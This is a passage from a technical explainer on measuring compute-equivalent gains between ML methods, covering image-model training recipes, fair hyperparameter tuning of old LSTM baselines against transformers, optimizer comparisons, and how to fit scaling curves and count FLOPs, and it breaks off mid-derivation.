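The short recipe is an efficiency gain, because it gives a better result with less compute. At the older recipe's budget, its CEG is at least 1/0.57, or about 1.8×. The long recipe is the most accurate, but its 4.3-point improvement took 6.7 times the compute, so this comparison alone cannot show whether it is more efficient. Moving from the medium recipe to the long one doubles the compute for another 0.6 points. (A small part of all three gains may come from testing, since the new recipes use a wider crop of each test image.)

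Calculating a full CEG for the long recipe would require knowing how much compute the older recipe needs to reach 80.4%. Training the same network for longer may never achieve that accuracy. In *Revisiting ResNets*, extending the training of ResNet-200 from 90 to 350 epochs lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Longer training helped only with added regularization.

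Training a larger network with the older recipe also raises accuracy. ResNet-152 reaches 78.3% this way, using about 2.8 times the compute of ResNet-50 if both train for 90 epochs. The short recipe gets ResNet-50 to 78.1% with 0.57 times the compute of that 90-epoch ResNet-50 run, which suggests a CEG of nearly 5× at that accuracy. This figure is rough because it combines results from different papers and the two accuracies differ slightly. It is also well above the minimum of 1.8× at the older recipe's budget, so the gain depends on the accuracy where it is measured.

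The best training recipe for a long run can work poorly for a short one. Wightman and colleagues left two techniques out of their short recipe, stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training) and repeated augmentation (using several altered copies of an image in one batch). Both tend to improve the final result but slow early learning. An experiment that stops at a modest accuracy, like the one with AlexNet, could therefore rank recipes differently from one that trains each network to the end.

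The ranking of two architectures can also depend on how long they are trained. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) reports errors for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that each use about 4 billion operations per image. After 100 epochs, the ResNet had the lower top-1 error, 22.5% compared with 23.3%. After 400 epochs, the transformer had the lower error, 19.6% compared with 20.7%. Doubling the ResNet's training from 200 to 400 epochs reduced its error by only 0.5 points.

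A network that needs fewer operations can still be slower. EfficientNet needed the fewest operations to match AlexNet's accuracy, but the improved ResNets in *Revisiting ResNets* were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's AI chips, than EfficientNets of similar accuracy. These ResNets combined new training, new sizes and two small architectural changes.

### Turning a ResNet into a modern network

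Liu and colleagues wanted to know why Swin, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, outperformed ResNets. They first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to Swin's. They then kept that recipe fixed and copied features of Swin's design one after another, without adding attention. They averaged each accuracy over three runs.

| Change | Top-1 accuracy after the change |
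|---|---|
| None: ResNet-50 with its older recipe | 76.1% |
| New recipe, with 300 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4% |
| Input cut into patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 79.5% |
| A separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filter moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| Filters enlarged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
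| Smoother activation function | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |

The final network, ConvNeXt-T, beat the comparable Swin model, which scored 81.3%. The recipe contributed 2.7 points of the 5.9-point gain and the architecture 3.2. The recipe change more than tripled the number of epochs, while the architectural changes added none and brought the network to about 4.5 billion operations per image, only slightly more than ResNet-50. The architectural gain is therefore closer to an efficiency gain than the recipe's.

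The gain attributed to architecture also depends on how well the training recipe suited the ResNet. Liu and colleagues used settings close to those for transformers, whereas Wightman and colleagues tuned theirs for ResNet-50 and reached 79.8% in the same 300 epochs. Using that figure as the baseline would reduce the architecture's contribution from 3.2 points to 2.2. ConvNeXt might also improve with its own tuning, so 2.2 is not a firm estimate either.

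Some of the steps make sense only in combination. Moving the filter to the start of each block lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but it also reduced the number of operations, which made larger filters practical. Enlarging the filters then recovered the lost accuracy with almost no additional computation. Similarly, layer normalization helped slightly near the end of the sequence, although earlier work had found that it gives worse results in the original ResNet.

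According to Liu and colleagues, researchers had already studied each of ConvNeXt's design choices separately during the previous decade, but had not combined them all. A larger ConvNeXt also outscored the comparable Swin model, 85.8% to 85.2%, after initial training on a bigger dataset of about 14 million images.

### Convolutional networks at large budgets

Vision transformers owed much of their reputation to results from pre-training on very large datasets. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) pre-trained vision transformers and ResNets on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, and tested them on other tasks. The transformers needed roughly 2 to 4 times less pre-training compute than the ResNets to reach the same performance.

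Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, object that comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers often use a weak convolutional baseline, typically the original ResNet. They trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. They kept the architecture and training procedure, and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Their budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss on held-out images fell along a roughly straight line against compute on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models. The best results came from increasing model size and the number of epochs at about the same rate.

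After further training on ImageNet, the largest NFNet reached 90.3% accuracy with about 110,000 core hours of pre-training. Two vision transformers had reached 90.2% and 90.3%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that pre-training them on the same chips would take 120,000 and 130,000 core hours. A larger transformer had reached 90.45% with an estimated 280,000 core hours. By these figures, the convolutional network is about as efficient as the transformers.

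The match is approximate, because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from earlier papers instead of retraining them. Those models had also trained on a slightly smaller version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images. The compute comparison depends on the chip, since NFNets run particularly well on the TPU-v4. The largest NFNet needs slightly fewer core hours than the two similar transformers on that chip, but on the older TPU-v3 it would need about 250,000 (the paper prints 250, apparently a slip), compared with 210,000 and 230,000 for the transformers.

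The measured advantage of attention over convolution ranges from almost nothing to about 4×, depending largely on whether the baseline is an NFNet or an older ResNet. Changes in architecture can still bring gains over a strong convolutional baseline. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention, and one of its networks nearly matched a large NFNet in half the TPU training time.

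## Tuning the old baseline fairly

The loss that an experimenter records depends on the training settings as well as the design. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, define the loss that a scaling law should describe as the lowest one over all settings:

L(N, D) = min over ξ of L(N, D; ξ)

Here ξ is a complete set of choices, such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Nobody can try every set, so a measured loss is always at or above this minimum, apart from random noise. The experiment overstates progress if the old design ends up further from its minimum than the new one, and understates it if the experimenter tunes the old design much harder than the new one.

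Small tuning errors can greatly change how much compute a design seems to need, because scaling exponents are small. If poor tuning widens the gap between a design's loss and the irreducible loss by a fraction r at every budget, the design needs (1 + r)^(1/α) times as much compute to reach a given loss, where α is its scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to their LSTMs, so widening the gap by 5% doubles the compute an LSTM seems to need, and widening it by 10% quadruples it. For their modern transformer, with an exponent of 0.093, widening the gap by 5% multiplies the compute by only 1.7. The comparison would therefore overstate progress even if poor tuning widened both designs' gaps by the same fraction.

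In practice, the old design is probably further from its best tuning than the transformer is. Researchers have spent years learning how to train and scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

### Retuned LSTMs in 2017

By 2017, several new recurrent networks had beaten the LSTM on standard language benchmarks. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that tuning explained much of the improvement. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* compared the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell. The recurrent highway network passes its state through several processing steps for each word. An automated search had designed the NAS cell.

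They gave all three designs the same parameter budgets, 10 million and 24 million, and handed the tuning to Google Vizier, a program that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. It adjusted the learning rate, weight decay, three or four kinds of dropout, and the share of parameters in the embedding table. For a four-layer LSTM, the search took about 1,500 trials. These are the perplexities on the test text of the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news:

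| Design | Earlier published result | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Even a 10-million-parameter LSTM beat the published results of much larger versions of the newer designs. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the first benchmark, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 65.9, compared with 69.8 for the NAS cell and 75.6 for the recurrent highway network. On a third benchmark, which tests prediction of the next character instead of the next word, the larger LSTM and recurrent highway network tied.

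Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random seeds and concluded that a difference of 1.0 in perplexity was reliable. The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over the NAS cell on the Penn Treebank is only a little above that. The LSTM's own score changed far more, from 69.0 to 58.3. That lowers the loss by 0.17, enough to change a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) considerably.

Some of that improvement came from changes to the model. Melis and colleagues added connections that skip layers and an optional layer that shrinks the network's output before it predicts a word. This layer alone improved some of the shallower LSTMs by 2 to 5 points. The datasets were also so small that much of the tuning was to prevent overfitting, which matters less with web text.

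The recurrent highway network gained much less from retuning than the LSTM did. Melis and colleagues think this is because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new model. However, they could not rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs.

Merity, Keskar and Socher independently reached a similar result in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017). Their three-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2, using a new way of applying dropout to the recurrent connections and an optimizer that averages the parameters over the later part of training. They chose their settings by trial and error and expected a finer search to find better ones.

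Settings that work well on one dataset can work poorly on another. With settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters trained by Melis and colleagues had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2. Tuning it on WikiText-2 lowered that to 65.9. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless took many of their LSTM's settings, including the weight decay, from Melis and colleagues, although they trained on a far larger collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate from scratch.

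### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Gundlach and colleagues searched for it separately in each of their architectures, at 11 widths from 32 to 256. (The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.)

At each width they tried eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before, so the highest was 56 times the lowest. Each trial used 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, or roughly one token per parameter. They then fitted a parabola to the eight final losses:

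L = a(ln η)² + b·ln η + c

Here η is the learning rate, and the parabola is lowest at ln η = −b/(2a), so the estimated best rate can fall between the tested rates. In an invented example, rates of 0.0032, 0.0056 and 0.0100 give losses of 4.03, 4.00 and 4.01, and the parabola through these points is lowest at about 0.0065. If the fitted curve had no lowest point, or had it outside the tested range, Gundlach and colleagues used the best tested rate instead.

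Finally, they fitted a power law, η = k·N^p, to the best learning rates for the 11 widths, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. They used this fit to set the learning rate for every full run, which evens out random errors at individual widths. Full runs used 40 tokens per parameter, so all eight trials at one width together used about a fifth as much compute as a full run.

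The short trials are the procedure's main weakness. With batches of 128 sequences of 128 tokens, a trial of the smallest model would last about 100 steps, compared with about 3,900 for its full run. The best rate for such a short trial may not suit a run 40 times as long.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found evidence of such shifts when they compared 11 optimizers on transformers. They looked for settings where no single value worked well at every model size and data budget. The learning rate was one of these for all ten optimizers they list. They therefore predicted the best rate from both model size and training tokens:

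h(N, D) = αN^(−A)·D^(−B) + β

Here h is the best value of the setting, and α, β, A and B are fitted constants. A rule based only on size can work if every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, because size then determines training length. Gundlach and colleagues kept this ratio fixed in their full runs but used a much smaller one in their trials. Part of the error cancels if the best rate changes with training length in the same way for both designs, but there is little reason to assume this of LSTMs and transformers.

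Gundlach and colleagues, who trained with AdamW, also used a batch size of 128 at every model size. Wen and colleagues found that the best batch size, weight decay and warm-up length for AdamW all changed with scale. In one of their searches, on a transformer with 130 million parameters, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263.

The learning-rate search also stopped at a width of 256, the width of the largest transformer, but the LSTMs went up to 384. The four widest LSTMs therefore used rates extrapolated from smaller models. Tuning errors in only the widest models matter more than equal errors at every size, because they change the slope of the curve. The LSTM curve covers roughly a factor of ten in compute. If the LSTM were perfectly tuned at the lower end but had a gap 5% too large at the upper end, its measured exponent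 would be too low by about 0.02, which is most of the difference between the LSTM's 0.067 and the transformer's 0.093.

Nothing in the experiment shows an error of that size. A full search at the largest width, with full-length runs, would test for one. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check for AdamW on a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, and their predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

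### The dropout check

Gundlach and colleagues checked one setting they had changed from the 2017 recipe. They trained one LSTM of width 64 with the dropout that Melis and colleagues recommended and another without dropout, and tuned the learning rate for each. The best loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without.

They estimate the irreducible loss at 1.9, so dropout made the gap above it 15% larger. If the same increase applied at every budget, the LSTM would need about eight times as much compute to reach the same loss. This conversion is rough because it extends a curve fitted to better-trained models out to a loss of 5.9. Still, keeping the inherited dropout setting might have made the measured progress several times larger.

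The check compares one set of dropout values with no dropout, at one small width. Light dropout could do better than either, though that is unlikely with plentiful web text.

### What happened when researchers retuned optimizers

Optimizers show how much the measured gap between an old and a new method can change with tuning. The older method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. It usually includes momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Adam adds a correction for the size of the gradient:

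w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Here w is a parameter, m is the running average of its gradient, v is the running average of its squared gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division keeps parameters with small gradients moving at a useful speed. AdamW is Adam with a separate term for weight decay.

Earlier work had reported that SGD could not train transformer language models. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which it could. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences, but fell behind at 256 and further behind at 1,024.

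With the number of tokens fixed, a batch size of 64 gave about 40,000 steps and a batch size of 1,024 gave about 2,500. SGD improved a lot with more steps, which suggests that it learns slowly with large batches but can still learn. In a transformer with 1 billion parameters, trained for 850,000 steps with a batch size of 16, SGD ended up outperforming Adam.

Srećković and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In a small batch, noise often gives the wrong sign, so many steps cancel out. Quadrupling the batch size roughly doubles the expected movement per step, until nearly all the signs are correct. For SGD at a given learning rate, the expected step does not depend on batch size.

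These results show that a comparison at one large batch size would greatly exaggerate Adam's advantage, but they do not show that SGD is as good as Adam when both are at their best. At a fixed number of tokens, Adam improved with larger batches up to a point, so a small batch can hold it back. Srećković and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and Wen and colleagues found weight decay essential for the best results with every optimizer they tested.

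Gundlach and colleagues used these findings when they measured the same gap. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with the recommended momentum of 0.98, no weight decay and a batch size of 64. AdamW's CEG over SGD was 1.67×. The two optimizers had nearly equal scaling exponents across model sizes, so the gain looks scale-invariant over the range they tested. However, the SGD runs were less stable, and they found it almost impossible to scale them with batches above 128.

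The best optimizer can also depend on the architecture. Merity and colleagues noted that SGD without momentum had traditionally outperformed Adam in language models, which at the time were mostly LSTMs. AdamW, though modern, may therefore not be the best optimizer for an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues did turn off Adam's momentum for the LSTM, following Melis and colleagues.

### Claimed speedups under equal tuning

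Wen and colleagues compared newer optimizers with an old baseline, AdamW. Papers proposing new optimizers had typically claimed that their optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Many of these papers used the same AdamW recipe, based on the one for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the recipe's peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

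They then tuned all 11 optimizers the same way. Starting from settings similar to the published ones, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this fully for six combinations of model size and data budget. For larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. This is close to a CEG, because the newer optimizers add less than 10% to the computation per step when implemented well. The largest speedup was 1.4×, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimizers were only about 1.1× as fast as AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, they predicted that Muon, one of the strongest newer optimizers, would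 do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Part of the decline with scale could come from tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues used predicted settings and confirmed them with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were worse for Muon, the comparison would understate its advantage. The finding that AdamW had been poorly tuned in earlier work does not depend on this.

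Using identical settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, Soap, removed its advantage over a competitor. The ranking also changed as the learning rate fell during training, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

Two careful, similar studies run at the same time disagreed about whether the optimizer Mars does better than Muon. Semenov and colleagues found that it does, and Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's group used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch in its most thoroughly tuned runs, while Wen's group used at least 0.4 million. The groups probably chose different batch sizes because of the hardware they had, since large batches suit many chips working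 in parallel.

### How much tuning each design should get

A simple rule is to give both designs the same number of trials, but this favours designs with few settings, or with settings that researchers already understand. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect in *Show Your Work*, using the task of classifying film reviews by sentiment. They ran 50 random trials of a convolutional network and 50 of logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Logistic regression had the better expected result with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did better with more.

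Giving each design equal compute or equal time for tuning favours those that need less of it to train. In the same experiment, a run took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so equal time would have allowed about 25 times as many trials of logistic regression, though the two ran on different kinds of chip. An equal number of FLOPs allows roughly as many trials of an LSTM as of a transformer of the same size, but an equal number of hours allows fewer trials of the LSTM because it has to process text token by token.

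Melis and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tuned until further gains stopped. This comes closest to the minimum loss in the definition above, but it takes a lot of compute, and the search can stop too early. Changing one setting at a time misses improvements that need two changes at once, such as a larger batch with a higher learning rate. A long search also increases the chance of selecting a lucky run. Melis and colleagues found that their best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average from retraining with the same settings, so luck had a limited effect. Retraining the chosen model with new seeds removes most of this bias.

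Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best result for each number of trials, instead of a single winner. If an experimenter has run random trials, no further training is necessary. For a loss, where lower is better, the expected best of n trials is:

E[best of n] = Σ v·(P(V ≥ v)^n − P(V > v)^n)

The sum runs over the observed losses v, and P is the share of trials with a loss at or above v, or strictly above it. Suppose five trials gave losses of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.8. The expected loss is 4.30 for one trial, 4.15 for the best of two and 4.04 for the best of five. Plotting expected loss against the number of trials for both designs shows whether their ranking changes with more tuning. According to *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a smaller model can look better than a larger one when the tuning budget is small, and the order can reverse when the budget grows.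 In a scaling experiment, too few trials could therefore make the old design seem to improve less with scale than it does.

The method's results still depend on the search range. Years of experience have narrowed the range for popular models, so a random trial of a transformer is more likely to use good settings than one of an LSTM. Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair.

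Another approach is to tune a small model and reuse its settings in larger ones. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, supports this by adjusting the initial parameters and each layer's learning rate as the network gets wider, so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same. However, transfer across widths does not by itself ensure that the settings suit longer training, and researchers have mostly tested μP on transformers. Barkeshli and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that μP achieves a given loss with fewer parameters than the standard method. An experimenter who uses μP for only one of the two architectures could therefore mistake a benefit of μP for a benefit of that architecture.

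| Rule | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Equal number of trials | Designs with few settings or well-known good ranges |
| Equal compute or time | Designs that are cheap or quick to train |
| Tuning until gains stop | Designs with more to gain from a long search |
| Expected best result for each number of trials | Designs with well-chosen search ranges |
| Settings transferred by width | Designs with well-tested transfer rules, mainly transformers |

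Tuning until gains stop is the best of these rules for a claim about what an old architecture can do. This should be done at least at several small sizes, with a check at the largest one. If that takes too much compute, the experimenter should run more tuning trials on the old design than on the new one. As Dodge and colleagues point out, when a lightly tuned model beats a heavily tuned one, tuning the winner further cannot change the result. Giving the old design more trials also makes the measured CEG more likely to be too low than too high.

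### Settings that nobody has found yet

Even a thorough search covers only the settings the experimenter thought to vary. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "golden" settings that would shrink the gap between old and new designs, or even change how it grows with scale. They give the example of SGD, which researchers long believed unsuitable for transformers until it turned out to work with small batches and high momentum.

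Some evidence suggests that the LSTM does not need precisely tuned hyperparameters. Melis and colleagues tested settings close to those of their best four-layer LSTM and found that most gave a perplexity within 3 points of the best, so their search probably did not miss a much better setting nearby. But this result is for the Penn Treebank, and a very different recipe might still do better.

Gundlach and colleagues are more confident in their results because these resemble earlier ones. Their transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with compute-optimal training, which supports the tuning of the transformer. The LSTM's exponent has no comparable check because so little work has been published on scaling LSTMs.

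### Signs of an under-tuned baseline

A best value at the edge of the search range is a clear warning sign, because the true optimum may be outside it. An expected-best curve that is still falling at the last trial is another. In both cases, the experimenter stopped tuning before finding out how good the old design could be.

The old model may also be poorly tuned if it does worse than published versions of similar size, or if a single late change improves it a lot. If removing dropout lowers the loss by 0.6, for example, the other inherited settings should be checked too. Settings copied from a different dataset or from the new design also need checking.

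Unstable training can indicate a poor combination of settings. Srećković and colleagues observed that SGD with large batches diverged without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and that clipping took effect far more often than with small batches. Gundlach and colleagues saw an unexpected bend early in the curve for their transformer trained with SGD. But a smooth curve does not guarantee good tuning, because a constant error shifts the whole curve without bending it.

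Readers often lack the information to judge whether a baseline was tuned fairly. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Only 10% reported the number of tuning trials, and 8% reported the ranges searched.

One test that takes little compute is to repeat the largest full run of the old design twice, once with half the learning rate and once with double. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curve, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOPs has a loss of about 4.8. If either run lowered the loss by just 0.03, the LSTM would need about 14% less compute to reach a given loss, and the CEG would fall by the same proportion.

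## Running the compute sweep and converting loss curves into an efficiency gap

The experimenter trains each method at several compute budgets, finds its best loss at each budget, and fits a curve through those losses. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio between the amounts of compute the two methods need to reach the same loss, according to their curves.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

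Suppose an LSTM and a transformer are each trained with 10^17 FLOPs. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, their losses would be about 4.78 and 4.16. Converting the 0.62 difference into compute requires knowing how fast loss falls as compute grows, which cannot be determined from one run of each model.

The answer also depends on which model's curve the experimenter follows. The LSTM would need about 37 times as much compute to reach 4.16, while the transformer could reach 4.78 with about one-fourteenth as much. Both figures are correct CEGs, but the first uses the transformer's budget as the reference compute and the second uses the LSTM's.

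A single pair also doesn't show whether one model was too large for its budget or had a lucky random seed.

### Choosing model sizes and training lengths

An IsoFLOP design is one of two common ways to find the best loss at each budget. The experimenter fixes a compute budget and trains several models, each splitting it differently between model size and data. A very small model cannot learn enough, and a very large one is trained on too little text, so a graph of loss against model size is U-shaped. The bottom of the U is one point on the compute-optimal frontier.

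Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, compared 16 transformer sizes at 12 compute budgets. The sizes ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times larger than the last, and the budgets doubled from 1.25 × 10^16 FLOPs. They left a budget out of the fit if the lowest loss usually fell at the smallest or largest size tested, because the true minimum could lie outside that range.

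The other way is to record the loss throughout each run, plot all the training curves together and keep only the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gives the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues did this with 16 LSTM widths and 12 transformer widths. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run stopped before its most efficient point. Training past that point doesn't affect the frontier, because by then a larger model has a lower loss at the same compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

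The weakness of this method is the learning rate schedule. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so a model halfway through still had a fairly high rate. A run planned to end at that point would have had a lower rate by then and reached a lower loss. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the rate this way substantially reduces the loss, and that the benefit grows with compute. Matching the schedule to every budget roughly doubled the compute used in their sweep, from 1.5 × 10^20 to 3.0 × 10^20 FLOPs. Using mid-run losses for both designs cancels part of the error, but LSTMs and transformers may not benefit equally from the lower rate.

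The split between model size and training data doesn't have to be exact. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues take from Hoffmann's 2022 fit, a model twice the best size for its budget, trained on half the best amount of data, needs about 16% more compute to reach a given loss. A model four times the best size, trained on a quarter of the data, needs about 76% more.

The best split of compute between model size and training tokens can differ between architectures. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with a modern version of xLSTM in 672 training runs, on models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At a given budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer but trained on a similar number of tokens, because attention took up more of the transformer's compute. With longer contexts, the best transformer size fell markedly,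 while the best xLSTM size barely changed. Using the transformer's ratio of tokens to parameters may therefore handicap an old recurrent design, so experimenters should test several ratios for each family.

### Counting compute

The 6 in the approximation C ≈ 6ND comes from the arithmetic of a matrix multiplication. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. The approximation suits an LSTM well because it uses each recurrent parameter once per token. For a transformer it leaves out the comparisons between positions. Porian and colleagues add these with:

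C ≈ 6(N + ndl)D

Here n is the context length, d the width and l the number of layers. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, the correction added 10% to 21% to their models' compute. It would add about 2% for the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, which had 128-token windows. Beck and colleagues used contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. They replaced 6ND with detailed formulas for each architecture because 6ND leaves out the difference in compute that they wanted to study.

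The layers that handle the vocabulary can cause a larger error. Looking up a token in the embedding table takes almost no arithmetic. The output layer is a matrix of the same size that scores every token in the vocabulary, and it takes as much arithmetic per parameter as any other layer. N should therefore include the output matrix once, even if it also serves as the embedding table, and exclude a separate embedding table.

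Leaving the output layer out of the compute count causes a much larger error for small models than for large ones. In the sweep by Porian and colleagues, it would have missed 93.5% of the smallest model's compute and 8% of the largest model's. Because the error shrinks with size, it also changes the slope of the curve. If every model were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the sweep would seem to cover a factor of about 430,000 in compute instead of 30,000, and a true scaling exponent of 0.10 would look like about 0.08.

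The error would also differ between architectures. In the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the shared table holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. Leaving it out would divide the LSTM's counted compute by about 17 but the largest transformer's by only 1.8, making the LSTM look far more efficient than it is. Even with a correct count, most of the LSTM's compute goes to scoring the vocabulary rather than to the recurrent layer, so a smaller vocabulary could change the comparison.

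Gundlach and colleagues avoided these formulas by measuring FLOPs with a profiler, a tool that records the operations a program performs. They ran it on one small batch and multiplied the result by the number of batches in the run. A profiler automatically counts attention and the output layer, but it may miss operations it has no rule for, such as an entire LSTM layer run as a single operation. The experimenter should compare the profiler's count with the formula for at least one model of each family and investigate any difference larger than a few percent.

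### How these choices changed published exponents

Porian and colleagues showed how much such details matter by explaining a well-known disagreement. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the first rule makes the model 7.6 times larger and the second only 3.2 times larger. (These exponents describe model size. They are different from the scaling exponent α, which describes the loss.)

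Porian and colleagues reproduced the earlier result and then corrected the setup step by step. These are their exponents on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for model size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Learning rate decline matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
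| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, with no decline | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

The original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best models had barely finished it, so they needed more data than they would have with a suitable schedule. This made the best model size look too small at low budgets and its growth with compute look too fast.

None of the first four confidence intervals contains the final estimate, even though each fit explained at least 99.3% of the variation. A narrow interval therefore shows that the points lie close to a line, but not that the experimenter counted compute correctly or trained the models well.

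The same mistakes affect the loss curve. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but had little effect at large ones. Poor settings therefore raised the small-budget end of the curve and made it look too steep, while leaving out the output layer made it look too shallow. The two errors happened to cancel almost exactly, so the flawed setup's loss curve nearly matched the corrected one.

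### Estimating the irreducible loss

Before fitting a straight line, the experimenter has to subtract the irreducible loss, E. Otherwise the exponents come out too small, by more than a factor of two in some cases that Barkeshli and colleagues examined. On the transformer curve from Gundlach and colleagues, a line through the raw losses at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs has an exponent of 0.053, compared with 0.093 after subtracting E. Beck and colleagues report exponents between 0.046 and 0.050 for xLSTM and transformers, but they fitted those lines without subtracting E, so their values are not comparable with exponents from fits that did.

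The loss floor, E, is hard to estimate because no model in a small sweep comes near it. Gundlach and colleagues fitted L = E + A·C^(−α) with E restricted to values between 1.3 and 2.2. The best value was close to 1.9 for each of their three model families, so they used 1.9 for all three. Sharing one floor makes sense because it is a property of the text rather than the network. The earlier estimates they list for web text range from 1.68 to 2.01, but these are only a rough guide because the floor depends on the tokenizer and on how much preceding text a model is given.

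Fitting a more flexible formula does not solve the problem. Beck and colleagues fitted loss as a function of both model size and data, with an extra exponent:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^γ

The exponent γ improved the fit, but changing only how strongly the fit discounted outliers moved the estimated floor for xLSTM from about 1.07 to 1.20. Barkeshli and colleagues criticize the simpler version of this formula, with γ = 1, because it often fits the losses significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Instead, they train a small neural network to predict the loss for any combination of model size and amount of data, then find the lowest predicted loss at each budget.

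### From two fitted lines to one ratio

After subtracting the floor, taking logarithms turns each curve into a straight line:

ln(L − E) = ln A − α·ln C

The experimenter fits one such line to the frontier of each family. Writing g for the gap above the floor, L − E, and solving for compute gives:

C = (A/g)^(1/α)

The CEG at a given loss is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

CEG = (A_old/g)^(1/α_old) / (A_new/g)^(1/α_new)

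If both methods have the same exponent α, g cancels out and leaves:

CEG = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

The gain is then scale-invariant. If the exponents differ, g remains:

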